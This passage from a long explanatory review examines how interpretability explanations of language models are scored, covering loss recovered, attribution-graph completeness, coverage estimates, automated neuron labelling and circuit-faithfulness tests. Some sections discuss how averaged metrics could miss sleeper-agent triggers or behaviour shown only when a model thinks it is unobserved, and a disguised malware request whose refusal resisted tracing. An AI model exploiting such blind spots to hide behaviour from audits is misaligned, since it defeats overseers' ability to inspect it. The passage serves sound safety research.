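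Nanda also doubted low scores because any replacement pushes the model into a slightly unfamiliar state, and later parts may malfunction for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Shlegeris asked why one should blame the method when the explanation might be wrong. Greenblatt was open to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation so that the later parts could adjust. But retraining could also teach the model to make up for whatever the explanation left out, so a better score afterwards would be hard to interpret.

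### Replacing every MLP layer

Inserting an autoencoder at one layer leaves the rest of the computation intact. Matching the original model is harder for the replacement models that Ameisen and colleagues built, because a cross-layer transcoder replaces all the MLP layers at once and an error in one layer feeds into the next. In their best-known result, the replacement chose the same most likely token as the original about half the time.

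That figure comes from an 18-layer research model and a transcoder with 10 million features. The team took short passages from a public collection of text and, to exclude boring cases, kept only the tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This removed tokens that the original got wrong, as well as easy tokens, on which the two models would probably have agreed more often. The figure is therefore not an agreement rate for ordinary text. It also cannot be converted into loss recovered, which depends on the probabilities as well as the top choice.

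When the features rebuilt the MLP outputs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the larger model, the error was 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active per token. For the small model, the error was 11.5%, with an average of 88 active. Haiku's error was higher even though its transcoder had three times as many features in total.

The attribution graphs have their own scores, which measure how much of the influence on the answer comes from features rather than error terms. To calculate them, researchers take the absolute value of each influence and scale the influences entering each node so that they add up to one. They then multiply the influences along every path through the graph.

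The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt's tokens. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error term, while that feature gets 75% of its input from the prompt and 25% from another error term. The replacement score is 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%. The completeness score is more lenient because it gives partial credit for each important node whose inputs are mostly readable, even if an error term interrupts the path further back.

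In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the small model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The graph for this prompt had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. These scores are for this one prompt and are not averages.

Cutting nodes to make a graph readable lowers its score further. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. The team's usual settings cut it to 55 nodes, which lowered completeness to 0.70, and a 27-node version reached only 0.58. A person could study 27 nodes carefully, but that version would be missing more than two-fifths of the important inputs.

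Error terms can also dominate a graph when an explanation would be most useful. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the team could not trace what had activated the refusal features. They suggest that the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike typical text. People who want to misuse a model have good reason to write such prompts.

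### Newer scores from smaller models

More recent work has improved the trade-off between readability and performance, though on models far below the frontier. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* that existing sparse substitutes for MLP layers significantly raise a model's loss. Their alternative splits a layer into tens of thousands of specialised sublayers and uses only a few for any one input. On models with up to 3 billion parameters, it kept more performance than transcoders at the same sparsity. Each sublayer is more powerful than a transcoder feature, which helps to explain the gain but could also make a sublayer harder to understand fully. However, the researchers found that the sublayers specialised about as well as transcoder features.

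Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, tested how much a small selection of features can do. They used cross-layer transcoders for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, open models with roughly one and two billion parameters. The task was to identify the indirect object of a sentence, as in the example of Mary, John and the drink. Their formula has the same shape as loss recovered, but it uses the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one:

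score = (preference with selected features − preference with corrupted input) / (preference of full model − preference with corrupted input)

With 200 features per prompt, the score was 0.43 for Llama and 0.55 for Gemma. With 50 features, it was 0.30 and 0.34. The results for Gemma varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.46 at 200 features. Chen and colleagues call this score "faithfulness", but it measures how much performance the features keep, not whether they work in the same way as the original.

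Chen and colleagues concentrate on selections of up to 200 features because they think people struggle to understand circuits of 400 or more. Within that limit, their best selections preserved about half of a simple preference in a small model. This is far below Greenblatt's standard, even though researchers have studied the task since 2022.

### Rare behaviours barely affect the average

Even if researchers built a substitute that met Greenblatt's standard, it could miss something dangerous, because loss is an average over all the tokens in a text and a rare behaviour hardly affects that average.

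Imagine a behaviour that matters on one token in a million. The substitute leaves it out, which costs 5 nats on that token. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. A cost of 5 nats means that the substitute gives the correct token a probability about 150 times too low.) The average loss rises by

5 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.000005

In the illustrative model, a substitute that was perfect in every other way would recover 99.99994% of the loss. Its compute-equivalent score would be about 99.99%, so that measure would be hardly more sensitive.

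A substitute could omit more than 900 separate behaviours of this kind and still meet the 90% standard. Together, those omissions would raise its loss by about 0.0048, which is the excess loss of a substitute whose performance corresponds to 90% of the original's compute. At the GPT-4 autoencoder's level of 10%, the illustrative model's excess loss would equal the loss from omitting nearly 25,000 such behaviours.

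Testers might not even see the behaviour. If it occurs independently on one token in a million, a sample of a million tokens has about a 37% chance of containing no example. A behaviour that depends on a secret password, or on signs that the model is no longer being tested, might never occur in the sample, and a substitute that omitted it would then lose no measured performance.

In a later review of his own essay, Charbel-Raphaël raises a related worry about "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when they encounter a particular trigger. He argues that an autoencoder trained on text without the trigger would reveal no feature for deception. He suggests that researchers try this, and admits that the comparison may be somewhat unfair to autoencoders.

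Greenblatt's standard requires that the missing 10% be no more important than the rest. But an average loss cannot show whether an explanation meets this condition. Someone would have to know what was missing, or at least have good reason to think that the gaps were spread evenly. The errors clustered on the disguised request for malware, an unusual and potentially harmful prompt, which suggests that the gaps may not be spread evenly.

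### Choosing the text

Researchers can make the test more sensitive by measuring loss on text where the behaviour is common. If the behaviour matters on one token in a hundred, leaving it out adds 0.05 to the average loss instead of 0.000005. In the illustrative model, assuming the same scaling curve, the compute-equivalent score would fall to about 36%. Loss recovered would still be 99.4%, so choosing better text does not fix a score whose baseline is too easy to beat.

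Shlegeris suggested choosing tasks on which a large model far outperforms a small one, then asking for an explanation that closes 80% of the gap. Explaining GPT-2's command of grammar would no longer help, because both models already have it. Greenblatt gave the example of a set of programming problems, and supposed that GPT-4 might solve 50% of them and GPT-3.5 20%. An explanation that solved 40% on its own would have to include something that GPT-4 had learned and GPT-3.5 had not. He doubted that anyone could produce one, because programming draws on so much of the network. Nanda was more hopeful about multiple-choice questions, where large models can improve quite suddenly on small ones.

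This kind of test suits dangers that people have already identified. A developer worried that a model will help with malware can collect requests for malware and measure how much performance the substitute keeps on them. For a tendency nobody has thought of, the developer has no obvious text to choose and can only use the overall average or search through what the substitute failed to capture.

### Studying the remainder

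John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, recommended such a search in a comment on the dialogue by Greenblatt and colleagues. He thought researchers should keep investigating the unexplained part until they reached 99%, as he believed other sciences do. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that with existing methods this destroys the simplicity that made the explanation useful, because a circuit has to include a large fraction of the model to recover 99% of the loss. Shah suspected that networks are messy at that level of detail, while Wentworth blamed primitive methods.

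The measurements on GPT-4 give each of them some support. Gao and colleagues found that autoencoders with more features were more accurate, but their equations fitted the results much better when they included an error that adding features would not remove. With 32 features active at a time, their formula implies that about a fifth of the variation in the activations would remain unexplained, however many features the autoencoder had to choose from. They suggest that this remainder could contain other kinds of structure or unstructured noise. Wentworth may be right that better methods would find any remaining structure. Researchers could perhaps ignore the remainder if it were noise, but the large drop in compute-equivalent performance suggests that at least some of what the autoencoder missed contributed to GPT-4's performance.

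Researchers can make some use of the remainder before they understand it. The error terms in an attribution graph show where an explanation has failed on a particular prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues use their scores partly to flag such prompts. On the disguised request for malware, a low score would be a reason not to trust the graph, even if the transcoder's average was good. This check works only on prompts that someone has run. Shah was not convinced that interpretability needs to reach 99% to be useful, but he was pessimistic about proving a model safe by listing everything inside it.

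## Counting how much of a model has been explained

A bad score on one prompt means that one explanation has failed. To find out how often explanations succeed, researchers calculate coverage, the share of prompts or model parts for which they have an acceptable explanation. Their figures for language models range from under 0.01% to about 90%, and much of that range comes from differences in what they count.

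### A quarter of the prompts

The best-known estimate of the share of prompts explained comes from a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, though they said this was hard to quantify precisely. They judged their own graphs and gave the figure without a sample size, a rule for choosing prompts or a definition of "satisfying".

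The prompts that researchers think of trying are not a random sample of what people ask a model. A team looking for interesting mechanisms may skip dull prompts that would have been easy to explain, or avoid long, messy ones that it would have failed to explain. The share of prompts it explains could therefore be too low or too high to represent ordinary use.

Even the successes are partial. Lindsey and colleagues say their best case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so success on a quarter of the prompts explains far less than a quarter of the model. Failures can also be ambiguous. In a study of how Haiku writes rhyming couplets, the team found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the poems. In the others, the transcoder may have missed the features, or Haiku may not have planned ahead.

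The method fails more often on some kinds of prompt than others. It holds attention fixed, and according to a follow-up in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, this makes the graph useless for many prompts, because the main thing to explain is which attention heads moved the information and why they attended where they did. To continue a repeated sequence, for example, a model mainly has to attend to the right earlier position. The method failed on the disguised request for malware because the transcoder could not represent its odd spelling. If failures are concentrated in certain kinds of prompt, the coverage figure depends heavily on the mix of prompts.

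### What a proper estimate would need

A better estimate would start with prompts drawn at random from a stated source, such as a month of users' requests. The researchers would write down what an acceptable explanation must contain before anyone saw a graph. Anthropic did something similar for neurons in a 2023 study of a one-layer model, using a rubric scored from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0. Cammarata explains that this score meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron.

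The judges should be people who did not build the graphs, and some of the graphs they see should be shams, perhaps with the feature labels shuffled. If 15% of the shams satisfied the judges, a 25% success rate on the real graphs would look much less impressive. Lindsey and colleagues believe their graphs revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they call this view subjective and say they ran no blinded comparison.

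Finally, the researchers would count every prompt and give an interval. For a success rate p on n random prompts, the usual approximation to a 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 25 successes in 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval is 0.25 ± 0.085, or roughly 17% to 34%. Five successes in 20 would give 6% to 44%, and 250 in 1,000 would give 22% to 28%. The interval accounts only for chance in which prompts were drawn, not for lenient judges.

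Such a study would not take much work. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours. At that rate, one trained person could judge 100 graphs in 100 to 200 hours, although follow-up experiments would take longer.

### Replacing the judges with fixed tests

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) measured prompt coverage without relying on human judgments of whether an explanation was satisfying. The team, mostly at Goodfire, searched Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, for small groups of neurons that serve the same function on many prompts. They estimated which neurons most influenced the prediction on each of 10 million prompts, grouped neurons that repeatedly appeared together, and tested the groups on another 10 million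 prompts.

The tests use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another and is zero when they are identical. A group explains its layers' contribution on a prompt if it passes all of these:

- Ablating the group changes the prediction substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7).
- Ablating nearly all the MLP neurons in the same layers also changes it substantially (at least 0.7).
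- Keeping the group while ablating the other MLP neurons in those layers changes it little (at most 0.2).

In the last two tests, the researchers also keep a few neurons that matter on a large share of all prompts. The middle test guards against the possibility that the layers do nothing on that prompt, which would make any group of neurons look sufficient.

One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Those six layers contain 86,016 neurons in total. On random prompts ending in "an", ablating the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while keeping them and ablating almost everything else in those layers gave 0.053.

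At least one group passed on 10.3% of the new prompts. A random baseline reached 3%, because Shilov and colleagues try many combinations of groups and layers on each prompt. The standard is also low, since a prompt counts if a group accounts for the contribution of a single layer out of 32. Coverage fell to 8.7% when they required one group to account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% when they required at least twelve.

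The prompts covered were mostly simple ones. A language model labelled the groups found at one search setting by what they seemed to do. Common phrases accounted for 31.3% of the prompts these groups covered, and retrieval and computation for 2.9%. The groups covered at most 5.7% of all prompts, so fewer than 0.2% of all prompts had an explanation involving retrieval or computation, the kind that would interest someone worried about a model's reasoning. Shilov and colleagues warn that some of the labels may be wrong.

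They also say that 10.3% is not an upper limit. Their method examines neurons only at the last position of the prompt, so it misses any mechanism that also depends on neurons at earlier positions. The 10.3% figure is lower than Anthropic's figure of a quarter, but other researchers can repeat the measurement on another model and interpret a change in the result.

### How one model labels another's neurons

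Coverage of parts needs a label for each part, and a large model has far too many parts for people to label by hand. Researchers therefore give the job to language models:

1. They collect passages on which a neuron is most active.
2. A language model reads the passages and writes a description of what they have in common.
3. A second model, or the same one in a fresh session, sees only the description and predicts where the neuron will be active in new passages.
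4. The researchers compare the predictions with the real activations.

The prediction can be a yes or no for each passage (detection) or an estimated activation strength at each token (simulation). *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a study of a model designed to be readable, used detection. GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons and then classified 20 new passages for each, half of which activated the neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

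Testing a label on equal numbers of active and silent passages makes it look more useful than it would be in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and the labelling model is right 87% of the time on both active and silent passages. In 100,000 passages, it would correctly flag 87 of the 100 active ones but wrongly flag about 13,000 silent ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be right.

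The passages for the final step also have to be new. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found a rule for 79% of randomly chosen units in a sparse autoencoder, but only 26% of the units passed a test on held-out text. A team could honestly report either number as its coverage, but only the lower one is evidence that the rules predict anything.

A neuron's label can score well even when the neuron has more than one meaning. *DUNE* (2026), which proposes a way to split neurons into more specific subunits, describes a neuron in a small Gemma model that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. Its label scored 0.93. The label for another neuron, which responds to web styling and conversation, scored 0.64. These are chosen examples, but they show that the score measures how well a description fits the test passages, and a description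 may fit them while missing half of what the neuron does.

Different labelling models can also disagree. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their labels, gives one feature from an autoencoder for Qwen3-32B the label "the impact, the most, the risks". Another model labelled the same feature as a detector of common function words such as "the" and "is". The two labels would lead to different predictions on most pages of English.

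Labels of this kind describe what activates a neuron, which may not be what the neuron contributes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John", although its automated description does not mention John. The neuron promotes this token both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when one asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its inputs cover two unrelated topics, but its output is the same for both.

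### From 1.7% to 90%

In 2023, a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Cammarata, who started the project, says it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In his October 2026 audit of Qwen3-32B at Goodfire, by contrast, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as the open-weight Kimi K3.

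Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and modern models, and both probably matter. But the OpenAI team measured how well a written label predicted a neuron's activations, whereas the audit counts how many jobs a pole has. The two percentages alone don't show how much of the rise comes from this change of measure.

The unit being counted also changed. In models such as Qwen3, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream, so the two signs push the model in opposite directions. Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. This is reasonable because the signs have different effects, but it raises the percentage. If every neuron did one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative, 100% of poles would have a single job even though no neuron did.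 If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles have one main job in only 81% of neurons.

Cammarata is cautious about the 90%. The figure depends partly on how weak an activation still counts. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When he counts only strong activations, he puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%, though from small samples. The figure also depends on what counts as one job. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He sees this as one concept growing branches, but a stricter judge might count two or three. He would have preferred to give no overall score, but included one because early readers felt lost without it.

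Even a small unexplained fraction can include many neurons. Llama-3.1-8B, a quarter the size of the model he audited, has about 459,000 MLP neurons and so about 917,000 poles. If 2% to 4% of those poles could not be explained, that would be 18,000 to 37,000 poles.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests labels more directly. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because for a Titanic neuron the judge only has to separate passages about the Titanic from passages about everything else. Separating them from passages about other shipwrecks would be harder.

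Simulation is a more demanding test. The researchers ablated a neuron, then put back activations that a model had estimated from the neuron's description. In the range where the neurons are strongly active, this undid 73% of the recoverable damage, which is a good result for short written descriptions. The test is close to the one Gao proposed for explanations of features. However, the researchers tested neurons one at a time, and errors could build up if descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once.

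### How many neurons a model needs

Tigges and colleagues report that neurons contribute to performance mainly when they are strongly active. They studied a mixture of experts, a model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, the experts. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each forward pass, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

If only the strongest activations matter, people have less to explain. But the surviving 8% can differ from token to token, so nobody can permanently discard the other neurons. Here too, whether a 2.9% rise in loss is "modest" depends on the scale. In the previous section's illustrative model, with a loss of 2.0 and a floor of 1.7, it would bring the loss to 2.058, the level of a model trained with about 31% of the compute. The true figure for Qwen could be quite different.

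inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected that these results came from one model and left out some of its neurons. Besides the experts that the router selects, the model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire's team had left it untouched. Counting its neurons, the share kept under Goodfire's rule is about 18%. If all active neurons compete in a single ranking, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss.

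The critics then applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Within each family of models without a mixture-of-experts design, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed for each token rose in every family.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
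| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Both sides can therefore cite the same experiment. As models grow, the share of neurons needed falls, which suggests that bigger models are tidier, but the number needed rises, so a full explanation of one token gets longer. The number matters more to a person trying to read the explanation. The experiment measured only how many neurons are needed, not whether people can understand them. To test the 90% claim, inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study.

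An independent audit would be valuable because Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### Ninety per cent or 0.01%

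Cammarata's essay drew praise and scepticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, collects several objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

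Hilton's and Cammarata's figures differ by a factor of at least 9,000, but both could be right. Cammarata counts poles that have a main job. "Inner workings" could also include how the model computes each activation, how attention selects information and how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer. A researcher might know what most neurons respond to and still explain almost none of that. Without an agreed unit, Hilton's 0.01% is better read as a judgement that very little is understood than as a measurement.

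The mix of text affects the result as much as the unit does. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that Goodfire's conclusions depend on which prompts and documents the researchers used. Interpretability is supposed to help with new and unexpected behaviour, so an explanation that works on familiar text has passed the easier part of the test. The post suggests testing explanations on sequences whose rule a model must learn from the prompt, nonsense, tokens known to make models malfunction, system prompts and jailbreaks. It also proposes that an explanation should help people predict the model's behaviour better than they could from reading the prompt.

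Two findings give good reason to take this objection seriously. The appealing pattern in a BERT neuron vanished when researchers changed the dataset, and Shilov and colleagues found that the groups they discovered depended on the text they had used to search. Goodfire's labels might still work on jailbreaks, but a percentage measured on ordinary text cannot show whether they do.

During a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This reassuring figure also depends on the choice of denominator, because they counted each occasion on which a neuron acts separately. A neuron that promoted ships on one occasion and tax law on another would count as adding one concept each time, although no single label would describe it. Counting this way may be right for explaining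 one answer, but it is less helpful for building a dictionary of the whole model.

### What a list of labels leaves out

Even if every neuron had an accurate label, someone who wanted to know why the model gave a particular answer would still have to work out how the neurons acted together. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that finding features is likewise not enough without knowing how they interact. Cammarata also accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

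Labels for individual neurons may not show whether a group has spare capacity or depends on one member. The six neurons that handle "an" could each carry much the same label, something like "promotes words that start with a vowel". Shilov and colleagues ablated the other MLP neurons in those layers, then removed members of the group in every possible combination. Removing any one neuron made almost no difference, even the one that did most when acting alone. Removing that neuron and one particular partner raised the average divergence from 0.06 to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, however, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

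Combinations of units can also have meanings that the individual units lack. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* looked at the tokens on which two units of a sparse autoencoder were both active. For some pairs, a language model could find nothing in common between the two units, yet the tokens they shared formed a clear concept. A dictionary with one entry per unit would omit that concept. Checking every pair is impractical, since the 30 million features in Haiku's transcoder form about 450 trillion pairs.

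More encouragingly, Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that these neurons generally represent related concepts. In such cases, accurate labels would at least suggest which neurons to examine.

Reading the connections between a model's labelled parts, as a programmer reads code, can mislead researchers about how those parts interact. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that features communicate through the residual stream, where their directions overlap, so a strong connection between two features can be useless or even harmful. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers had already found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Someone who trusted the labels and connection strengths would infer mechanisms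 the model doesn't have. To find out which connections matter, researchers have to run the model and intervene on it.

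## Testing whether an explanation is the model's own mechanism

Interventions matter because two programs can give the same answers by different steps. Suppose a program checks whether a list of ten whole numbers, each between 1 and 10, contains every number from 1 to 10. It could sort the list and compare it with the numbers 1 to 10 in order, or it could look for duplicates. Both methods are right on every list, so you can't tell from the answers which one the program uses. Pausing the program and changing a stored value would make it easier to tell, because changing a half-sorted list would have different effects from changing a record of duplicates.

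A readable substitute for a language model could match its every output but compute those outputs differently. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes the mechanism the model uses. Researchers test faithfulness by changing the model's activations and checking whether the explanation predicts the effects.

### Activation patching

The basic intervention is activation patching, in which researchers overwrite an activation with the value it had on a different input. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, give an example in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19". A sensible completion is a number above 73. To test a proposed circuit for this behaviour:

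1. Researchers draw the model as a graph of attention heads and MLP layers, and mark the edges that belong to the circuit.
2. They write a corrupted prompt that resembles the original but lacks the crucial information. Here they change 1973 to 1901, so almost any ending gives a later year.
3. They run the model on the corrupted prompt and store its activations.
4. They run it again on the original prompt, but feed in the stored activations along every edge outside the circuit.
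5. They compare the result with the untouched model's.

If the circuit carries everything that matters, the model should still favour years after 1973 when researchers patch only the edges outside the circuit. They can also patch only the edges inside it, which should remove the preference.

Replacing activations with those from a corrupted prompt disturbs the model less than setting them to zero, and it isolates one piece of information. But the test only detects parts that behave differently on the two prompts. A part that registers that the sentence is about dates behaves the same on both, so patching it changes nothing, even if the model's answer depends on it.

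### Six published circuits

Shi and colleagues set three criteria for an ideal circuit and devised a strict statistical test for each:

- Behaviour preserved: on a random example, the circuit alone and the whole model should be equally likely to get the better score.
- Behaviour localised: once researchers remove the circuit, the scores of what remains should be statistically independent of the whole model's scores.
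- Circuit minimal: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge that researchers had added at random.

They tested six circuits. Two came from hand-programmed transformers, so the correct circuit was known in advance, and both met the criteria. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models, and none passed all three tests.

| Discovered circuit | Model | Preserved | Localised | Minimal |
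|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence (induction) | Toy transformer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Naming the next variable in a code comment | Toy transformer | No | No | Yes |
| Identifying the indirect object | GPT-2 small | No | No | No |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | No | No | No |

A circuit can fail these tests and still include much of what produces the behaviour. Both GPT-2 circuits imitated the model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. But they also included many edges that the behaviour did not need. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit, and about half from the later-year circuit, with little effect on how well each imitated the model.

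A circuit passes the first two tests when the statistics don't detect a problem, so a pass may only mean that the test was not sensitive enough. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real problem.

### What to put in place of the missing parts

Shi and colleagues found that patching the GPT-2 circuits alone did more harm than patching the entire model. This anomaly disappeared when they set activations to zero instead, so part of what they had measured came from the method of removal.

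*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested a proposed circuit by keeping only its attention heads and replacing the output of every other head. The result depended on the replacement outputs. With one kind, the circuit did no better than a random set of heads of the same size, or no heads at all. It did much better when the replacements came from similar prompts that used the same answer labels. On one set of prompts, the model's margin in favour of the right label fell by 0.28 when the researchers kept the circuit, by 0.65 when they kept random heads and by 0.69 when they kept none. By that measure, the circuit preserved about 59% of what the heads contributed.

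Researchers have good reason to prefer the second kind of replacement, because activations from a prompt with different labels bring in misleading information. But if they chose the replacement after seeing the scores, they could make the same circuit look worthless or fairly good.

A circuit's score also depends on the prompts used to test it. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), one small GPT-2 circuit for identifying the indirect object scored 0.07 on sentences with two people, the kind used to find it, and −0.62 on sentences with three. A circuit may therefore explain how a model handles one template without explaining the general skill.

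*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out another weakness of removal tests. Removing a circuit may do great harm because the circuit contains general-purpose parts that support many tasks. For example, ablating the parts that let a model read English would stop it from naming Austin as the capital of Texas, but those parts are not the mechanism for recalling state capitals. The paper proposes measuring whether the damage is specific to the task.

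### Testing the steps

A circuit shows where a behaviour happens without saying what each part computes. Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction test claims about the steps themselves.

Causal scrubbing, Gao's preferred check, replaces a model's activations on one input with its activations on another that the explanation treats as equivalent. For example, if certain features in the Dallas example represent only the state, swapping in their activations from a prompt about Houston should not change the model's answer. But scrubbing does not penalise needless detail. An explanation that treats every difference between inputs as important cannot fail, because it allows no swaps.

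Causal abstraction requires the explanation to predict how an answer will change. Researchers write the explanation as a short algorithm and match each of its intermediate variables to a place in the network. They then carry out interchange interventions:

1. Choose two inputs, such as the prompts about Dallas and Oakland.
2. Run the algorithm on the Dallas prompt, but replace the intermediate result "Texas" with "California". It now gives "Sacramento".
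3. Run the network on the Dallas prompt and replace the matching activations with those from the Oakland prompt.
4. Count a success if the network also answers "Sacramento".

The score is

interchange accuracy = interventions on which network and algorithm agree / interventions tried

Anthropic's experiment with Texas and California was a rough version of one such intervention. A full test would use many pairs of cities and cover every variable in the algorithm.

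### Anthropic's checks on its replacement models

Attribution graphs need this kind of testing because they describe a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues checked how well the graphs predict what happens in the original model.

On 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every feature in turn and measured the effect on the output. A feature's influence in the graph, added up over all paths, predicted this effect better than its direct connection to the output or the strength of its activation. They also compared the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another with the measured effect of ablating the first. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. The graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which, but they will put many pairs of effects in the wrong order.

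A broader check was less reassuring. The team made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, then compared how later activations shifted. One layer later, the shifts in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The discrepancies grew with each layer, and errors in the size of the shifts grew even faster than errors in their direction, so an explanation with many steps is less secure than one with few. Transcoders with more features rebuilt activations more accurately but did slightly worse on this check, so a better reconstruction score does not guarantee a more faithful explanation.

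Steering experiments, which strengthen or suppress chosen features, can also look more convincing than they are. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the probability of a word. Ameisen and colleagues explain that, with attention held fixed, suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically, because the graph's direct connections come from the same arithmetic as the intervention. The real test is whether C and the word's probability change as predicted. The team also made success easier by changing whole groups of features at once, checking mainly the direction of the effect, and often choosing the layer where the effect was largest.

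One of their arithmetic experiments shows that an intervention can support part of an explanation. For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the team suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit but kept the tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The tens digit stayed at 9 both times, which supports the claim of separate routes, but the second result did not match the more detailed account of how the last digit changes.

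The transcoder's design can hide steps. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country, separate transcoders for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer version merged the repeated steps, so the loop disappeared from the graph. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it is less faithful if the original model contains the loop.

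### Two circuits that both pass

Even a circuit that met all three of Shi and colleagues' criteria might not be the only one. Take a small network that computes "exclusive or": its output is 1 if exactly one of its inputs, A and B, is 1. Suppose it contains two routes to the answer:

- Route 1 computes "A or B" and "A and B", and gives 1 if the first is true and the second is false.
- Route 2 computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and gives 1 if either is true.

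A final gate gives 1 if either route does.

| A | B | A or B | A and B | Route 1 | A but not B | B but not A | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

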